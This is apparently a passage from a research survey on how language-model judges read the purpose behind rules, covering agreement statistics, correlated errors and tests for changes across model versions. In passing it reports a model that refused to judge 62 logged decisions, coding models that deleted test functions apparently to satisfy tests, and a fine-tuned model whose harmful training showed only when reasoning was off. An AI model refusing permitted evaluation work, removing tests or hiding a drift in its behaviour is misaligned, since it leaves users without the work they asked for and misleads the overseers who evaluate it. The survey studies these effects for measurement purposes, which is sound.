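A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two judges, estimates chance agreement from all the judges' pooled rates. Here the judges flagged 40% of responses on average. Two judges flagging that share at random would both flag 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and both pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree on 52%. The observed agreement was 72%, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues report and describe as moderate.

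Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more of the responses than o3 did. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged and more, the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of responses. They disagreed on 32.5%, of which only Claude flagged about 22.5 points and only o3 flagged about 10. Strictness explains almost none of the disagreement between o3 and Gemini, which flagged almost the same share.

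One dispute concerned a parent who wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The response was a detailed outline without those topics. o3 judged the outline compliant because the science it included was accurate. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because the specification calls for factual accuracy and the outline deliberately omitted well-established theories.

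Zhang and colleagues checked the cases they present and attribute most such disagreements to interpretation, not oversight. Differing views of the rule's purpose could well be involved in this one. A judge that reads the accuracy rule as a way to stop the assistant from telling falsehoods has no reason to object to the outline, while one that reads it as a way to leave people well informed does. But the judges might also differ on how much freedom parents should have, or on which of the specification's many rules should prevail. A rationale edit could test whether purpose is the cause by stating each of the two purposes in turn. If both judges passed the outline under the first and failed it under the second, differing purposes would best explain the disagreement. The researcher would also need to show them the accuracy rule by itself, since *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent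 Multi-Rule Interpreters* found that judges read rules differently inside a full set.

The kappa comes from requests that models wrote to force a conflict, so it probably understates how well these judges would agree on everyday requests.

### Newer models and better baselines

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often a model agrees with itself, which the earlier studies did not. Six models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini, each read a principle and two responses, then judged whether the principle applied and, if so, which response it favoured. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they picked the same response 73% of the time, while the same model agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time.

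Most of the disagreement between models, very roughly 19 or 20 of the 27 percentage points, would have appeared with only one model. Models had generated the principles from people's choices between responses, and many were vague, so the proportions may differ for rules that people wrote. Still, if each model on a panel answers only once, some of this noise will look like differences in how the models read the rule.

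In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) score disagreement as 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average probability that a rater allows a case. They split this score into uncertainty within each rater and differences between raters. If three judges always allow the quiet dog and two never do, the score is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, all of it between raters. If all five are completely undecided, the score is 1, all of it within raters. Entropy calculated from one verdict per judge could be the same for both panels.

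They also ask separately whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits the case. Someone who answers no to both indicates that the policy doesn't address the case, which is probably the right answer for the soup. In their data on university speech policies, scores from simulated raters correlated with real disagreement among people. But a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, simulated every rater, so a purpose that it always reads into a rule would produce no disagreement among them.

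The newest models seem to agree more, though on easier material. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon judged whether 200 logged decisions violated a policy, and kappa for each pair was between 0.62 and 0.77. Half of the decisions were violations, a quarter were benign and a quarter were uncertain. The panel's majority matched the reference label on at least 98% of the violations and benign decisions, and on 85% of the uncertain ones. Fable refused to judge 62 of the decisions. A higher kappa on this sample doesn't show that newer models read disputed rules more alike than the three judges of 2025 did.

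Models also still differ in strictness. *BMMS* (2026), which measures how well models comply with policies, replaced its main judge with other models and found a Google model more lenient and an OpenAI model stricter. A proper replication would give current models the 56 rules, run each prompt several times, and let the judges answer that a rule doesn't apply.

### Agreement that comes from shared training

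A unanimous answer from a panel of models may be no better evidence than one model's answer. Models learn from much of the same text, and if most of what people have written about dogs in restaurants concerns noise, all five judges may assume the rule is meant to prevent noise. Entropy would then be zero, just as it would be if the answer were clear from the rule's wording.

Research on factual questions suggests that this is a serious worry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large dataset and 60% in another, about twice the baseline or more. It also reports that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that carries over to rules, replacing weak judges with strong ones would make a panel less independent.

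Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same questions correlated at about 0.65 by the more robust methods, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. If the errors of five judges correlated that strongly, averaging them would reduce error only about as much as averaging 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.65) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. Verdicts on rules may behave differently from numerical estimates, but agreement among five models should still count as much weaker evidence than it seems.

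Models may agree because they share training or because the rule has an obvious purpose that nearly any reader would think of. Similarly, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, so raw agreement has to be compared with how much agreement each question tends to attract. A panel of models therefore needs a panel of people for comparison. If people also assume that the dog ban is about noise, the models' agreement reflects a common reading. If people are divided and the models aren't, something in the models' training probably produced the consensus.

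### Ambiguity collapse

Some critics think that agreement of this kind would be worse than disagreement. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate people would normally have about it. They say that models often have to pick a meaning to be useful, and that this is harmless in many cases. They worry more when the choice is invisible and nobody can contest it.

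Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this to the work of He and colleagues, who treat disagreement among judges as something to reduce. In their view, a rule that divides the panel in 85% of scenarios is one on which reasonable people disagree too, and the developer has quietly left the choice to a model. If every judge had reached the same verdict, a model would still have made the choice, but the developer would have had no sign that there was one. They call this "monoculture" and suggest that it might be more troubling than disagreement, because it looks like proof that only one reading is correct.

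The general point is sound and applies as much to purposes that models read into a rule as to contested words. He et al. partly concede this when they say their rewriting method doesn't guarantee alignment with the rulemaker's intent.

The example is less convincing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpret the 85% as disagreement about what benefits humanity, but the rule requires a response to "indicate a desire" for that benefit, and the scenarios are a random sample of ordinary chats. The judges may have disagreed about whether a soup recipe has to indicate any desire at all, which isn't a moral disagreement. Reading the disputed scenarios would show how many involve a real conflict of values.

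### Separating purpose from values and ability

Running the four-condition comparison on a whole panel would help with both problems. The table gives invented results for the quiet dog. Each number is how many of five models answer that the customer broke the rule.

| Panel | Silent | Words-only | Noise rationale | Allergy rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
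| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Panel A has zero entropy in every condition, yet all five models seem to be reading a noise purpose into the unexplained rule. This is visible only when their answers are compared with those in the words-only condition. The models in Panel B split 3–2 when no purpose is stated and agree whenever one is, so they probably differ in what they assume. The two that object may be assuming an allergy purpose or none, and the quiet cat described earlier would help to distinguish these. The models in Panel C stay divided whichever purpose is stated, so differing assumptions about the purpose can't be the main cause. They may differ in values, in ability, or in how much weight they give to a stated purpose.

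Ability is the easiest of these to check, using control cases like the unruly dog and the customers who brought no animal. The researcher should leave any model that gets those wrong off the panel. Values are harder to check, because a model that favours dog owners may still understand the rule. Replacing the dog with something that attracts less sympathy, such as a silent radio under a "no radios" rule, would show whether the same models still dissent.

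## Whether a reading survives a change of model version

A business that relies on a single model still has to deal with disagreement among models, because the developer will eventually replace that model. Suppose the restaurant's owner uses an assistant to answer her staff's questions about the house rules. The assistant used to answer that "no dogs" covers every dog, but after a change of model it answers that staff should let quiet dogs in. Her staff now enforce a different rule under the same sign, and she may not find out until a guest complains.

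OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* documents a replacement of this kind. ChatGPT users can build custom GPTs, assistants that follow their builder's written instructions. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, and custom GPTs that used them moved automatically to the closest GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 model. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April. The builders' instructions stayed the same, but a different model now interpreted them. In its announcement two weeks before the retirement, OpenAI (2026) also said it was working to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". A less cautious model could well allow a quiet dog that its predecessor would have turned away, although OpenAI's remark wasn't about how its models read rules.

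Companies that use models through OpenAI's programming interface have more control because they can request a specific dated version, but those versions don't last either. OpenAI's developer documentation separates models with an announced retirement date from models that no longer accept requests. According to *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Mini will shut down on 11 December 2026. Nunes and colleagues used that version in their second experiment, so nobody will be able to repeat that part of the experiment exactly after then. Anyone who wants to compare an old model with its replacement has to collect the old model's verdicts before it shuts down.

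### Designing a version test

In a version test, the researcher gives the old and new models the same bank of rules and cases and compares their verdicts case by case. Before seeing any verdicts, the researcher should finish the bank and label the over-inclusive and under-inclusive cases for each rule's likely purposes. *Alteron* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a short code computed from the file so that any later edit can be detected.

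The researcher also has to keep the settings the same, including the system prompt, the temperature and the amount of reasoning. The amount of reasoning can hide a change completely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained one model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a copy trained on correct advice. The two were indistinguishable on questions about self-interest when reasoning was on, but when it was off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often.

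A model's short name is not enough to identify a version, because the developer can point that name at a newer model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its October 2025 tests of GPT-5 with another team's August tests of GPT-5. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones roughly tenfold in August, but by October helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by about as much. GPT-4o's results were similar on both occasions, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain the reversal.

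Each case needs several draws. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 exam questions, using ten answers per question. A single answer at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions on which the ten answers indicated a reliable change. Of the changes that the single answers did flag, 25% were within the noise. (The abstract gives this as 25% of unchanged questions, but the counts in the paper make that figure about 5%.)

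Finally, the researcher runs the old version twice and compares the results. Any difference between the two runs is ordinary noise. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations, and the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the self-interest questions. Moving an unmodified model to a different server also shifted its results by up to about 3 points, so it is better to test both versions on the same system where possible.

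### Net change and churn

Suppose a bank has 200 cases, all in the silent condition, and each model's verdict on a case is the majority of nine draws. The old version finds a breach in 100 cases and the new one in 90. These invented results give the flips behind that difference:

| | Old version to new version | Old version to itself |
|---|---|---|
| "Broken" to "not broken" | 14 | 4 |
| "Not broken" to "broken" | 4 | 4 |
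| Net change | 10 fewer breaches (5 points) | None |
| Churn | 18 cases (9%) | 8 cases (4%) |

Net change is the difference between the two kinds of flip, and churn is their total. The owner can use net change to see whether the new model is stricter or more lenient overall, and churn to see how many individual verdicts she can no longer rely on.

An exact McNemar test checks whether the net change could be chance. It uses only the 18 cases that flipped. If the new version were no stricter or more lenient than the old one, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is then

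2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) ÷ 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.03

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four flips in the rarer direction. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the imbalance. It may still explain many of the individual flips, because the old version produced eight when compared with itself. One such comparison gives only a rough idea of the noise, so it is worth doing several.

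The test also assumes that the cases are independent, which they won't be if many share a rule. If nine of the 14 flips concerned "no dogs", they would mostly be evidence about that one rule. Kaplan had the same problem with paraphrases of a single question and dealt with it by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. A researcher with several cases per rule can likewise resample whole rules with all their cases.

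Even without that problem, 200 cases are too few to detect small shifts reliably. The standard error of the net change here is about 2.1 points. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable shift as 2.8 standard errors, or about 6 points here, which a test would detect 80% of the time. The test would miss a true shift of 5 points about a third of the time. Detecting a shift of 3 points as reliably as one of 6 would take about 800 cases. So a researcher who finds no change should also report how large a change the test could have missed.

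To learn whether purpose is involved, the researcher looks at which cases flipped. Suppose the old version counted 100 cases as breaches, 40 of them over-inclusive, and the new version excuses 14 of the 100, 12 of them over-inclusive. If the flips were random, about five or six of the 14 would be over-inclusive, so finding 12 suggests that the new version gives assumed purposes more weight.

General leniency is a rival explanation, because a slightly more lenient model would be much more likely to excuse the quiet dog than a dog that bites the waiter. If the new version also excuses the 12 cases in the words-only condition, it has probably become more lenient, or worse at following the instruction to apply only the words. If it excuses them only in the silent condition, an assumed purpose is the better explanation. Both versions can also be told the purpose. If they then give the same verdicts,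 the new version is probably readier to assume a purpose. If the new version still excuses more cases, it may be giving more weight to purposes in general.

### When the average stays the same

A model can change how it reads purposes without changing how often it finds a breach, because reading for purpose can both narrow and widen a rule. Suppose a new version no longer finds a breach in 20 over-inclusive cases, such as the quiet dog, but now finds one in 20 under-inclusive cases, such as the squealing pig. The total number of breaches is unchanged, and a McNemar test on the whole bank gives p = 1. Yet 40 verdicts have changed, all in the direction that giving more weight to purpose would predict. Testing the two kinds of case separately would reveal the change, since each test would show a 20 to 0 split, for which p is about two in a million.

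Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary run on seven dimensions of behaviour, the overall score did not change after harmful training, although two dimensions shifted clearly.

Cacioli's results show that a new model version can score slightly higher on average yet do worse on many questions. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, and was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%.

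These figures probably overstate the churn. Cacioli used one noise threshold for all the questions in each comparison, and a difference of two answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. If both versions had an even chance of answering a question correctly, they would differ by at least that much about half the time by luck. But most of the churn remains under a stricter threshold. Counting only differences of four or more answers out of ten still leaves about 15% of the questions for Llama and 24% for Qwen.

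Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied only negative flips, in which the old version answers correctly and the new one doesn't. Low confidence in the old version didn't fully explain these flips, so a version test should include cases on which the old model seemed sure as well as borderline ones. A test of verdicts on rules should also count flips in both directions, because a textualist and a purposivist would disagree about which flips were for the worse.

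### What comparisons of releases have found

No published study seems to have compared successive versions of a model on the same rules both with and without a stated purpose, so there is no direct evidence on whether purpose importation changes between releases. Nunes and colleagues tested two groups of models on similar cases, partly because some models in the first group had been retired. But the models in the second group were smaller and cheaper, and the prompts also differed, so a difference between the groups can't be attributed to the change of version. Purushothama and colleagues compared models and wordings on insurance disputes, but not successive releases.

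In the best-known study of changes between releases, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, and that it also answered fewer sensitive questions. The study showed that a service can change substantially within three months under one name, but it is now mainly of historical interest and offers little evidence about how current models read rules.

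The most relevant recent evidence comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of requirements that developers leave out of their prompts. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, such as giving travel advice. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and omitted the other ten. The researchers then checked how well three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 met the stated and unstated requirements. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this.

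Written instructions seem to survive updates better. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measured how much more often coding agents followed a rule when it was added to their instructions. The gains were similar in 12 comparisons between older and newer generations of the same model family. The one exception came from a separate analysis, in which Qwen 2.5-7B gained about 8 points less than Qwen 3-8B.

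These two studies suggest that a model update is more likely to disturb what the author left to the model than what the author wrote down. An imported purpose is left to the model, so it may be among the less stable parts of the model's reading. This is only an analogy, because making an answer easy to skim is a habit of style, and neither study asked a model to judge whether someone had broken a rule.

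Default readings can also change abruptly between versions. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all dropped the test functions from Rust code, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. Claude Haiku 3 kept a similar kind of test in Python, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. The paper suggests that the earlier Opus models treated the tests as a specification to satisfy rather than as content to preserve. If so, the versions differed in what they took the tests to be for, which is close to a difference about purpose. But the paper infers this from the models' output, and a change in coding habits would produce the same output.

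Models' content moderation also changes over time, but these changes don't show how models read rules. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all of them, as OpenAI had said it would. Without any announcement, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion in September. Outsiders can't see the policies behind these refusals, so they can't tell whether the company changed a rule or the model began to read the same rule differently.

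Cacioli found that Qwen 3 did worse than an earlier version on law questions but better on economics, physics and psychology. It improved on about eight law questions for every ten on which it got worse. These were multiple-choice exam questions with an official answer, so the decline may reflect weaker legal knowledge more than a different approach to interpretation.

### Replacing the judge as well

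A version test doesn't need a judge model if the model under test gives a plain yes or no. It usually needs one if the model writes free-form replies or takes actions under a rule. Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't have to be perfect as long as the same judge assesses both versions, because its biases then largely cancel out in the comparison.

That no longer works if the developer upgrades the judge at the same time. Suppose the restaurant's assistant and the judge that monitors it both get a new version, and the share of the assistant's replies that break the house rules falls from 20% to 12%. The owner might conclude that the assistant now follows her rules better. She can check by having each judge assess both sets of replies:

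| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant's replies | 20% | 12% |
| New assistant's replies | 20% | 12% |

In this invented case the assistant hasn't measurably changed, and the whole improvement comes from a more lenient judge. She can check this only if she has kept the old replies and can still use the old judge.

Requesting a dated version of the judge may not be enough to keep results stable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback, and measured how strongly the evaluator shaped their preferences. The effect was large in all eight runs in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight in June, although the researchers had confirmed that the protocol and dated version were the same. They consider an unannounced update to the model the only plausible explanation. A software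 fault also seems possible, since a program might record exactly zero in every run if it could no longer parse the evaluator's answers. Researchers can guard against both problems by having the judge reassess a fixed set of old replies before each comparison.

Even if the judge stays the same, it will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots, as Kaplan acknowledges. A judge that reads "no dogs" as a rule about noise may accept both an assistant that turns quiet dogs away and one that lets them in. If an update made the assistant start letting quiet dogs in, this judge would report no difference. Asking each version of the assistant directly whether a quiet dog breaks the rule would avoid the problem.

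### Test items in the training data

Publishing a test bank can also create a false difference between versions. The old model may have finished training before the bank appeared online, while the new one may have trained on the cases and articles that discuss them. If those articles describe the quiet dog as a case that the rule's purpose doesn't cover, the new model might excuse the dog because it memorized the example. The results would look like an increase in purpose importation across all rules, even if the new model reads unfamiliar rules as the old one did.

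The bias could also go the other way. Memorised examples may partly explain why the models that Nunes and colleagues tested were more literal about published stories than about new ones.

The best safeguard is to write a second set of cases after the new version's training cutoff and run both versions on both sets. The researcher should compare how much the verdicts change between versions in each set, not the verdicts in one set with those in the other, because sets that look equivalent may still differ subtly. Suppose the new version excuses 12 more over-inclusive cases than the old one in the published set. If it also excuses about 12 more in an equally large fresh set, its reading has probably changed. If it excuses no more in the fresh set, leaked examples are the likelier cause. The fresh set has to be ready before the old model shuts down, since both versions need to judge it.
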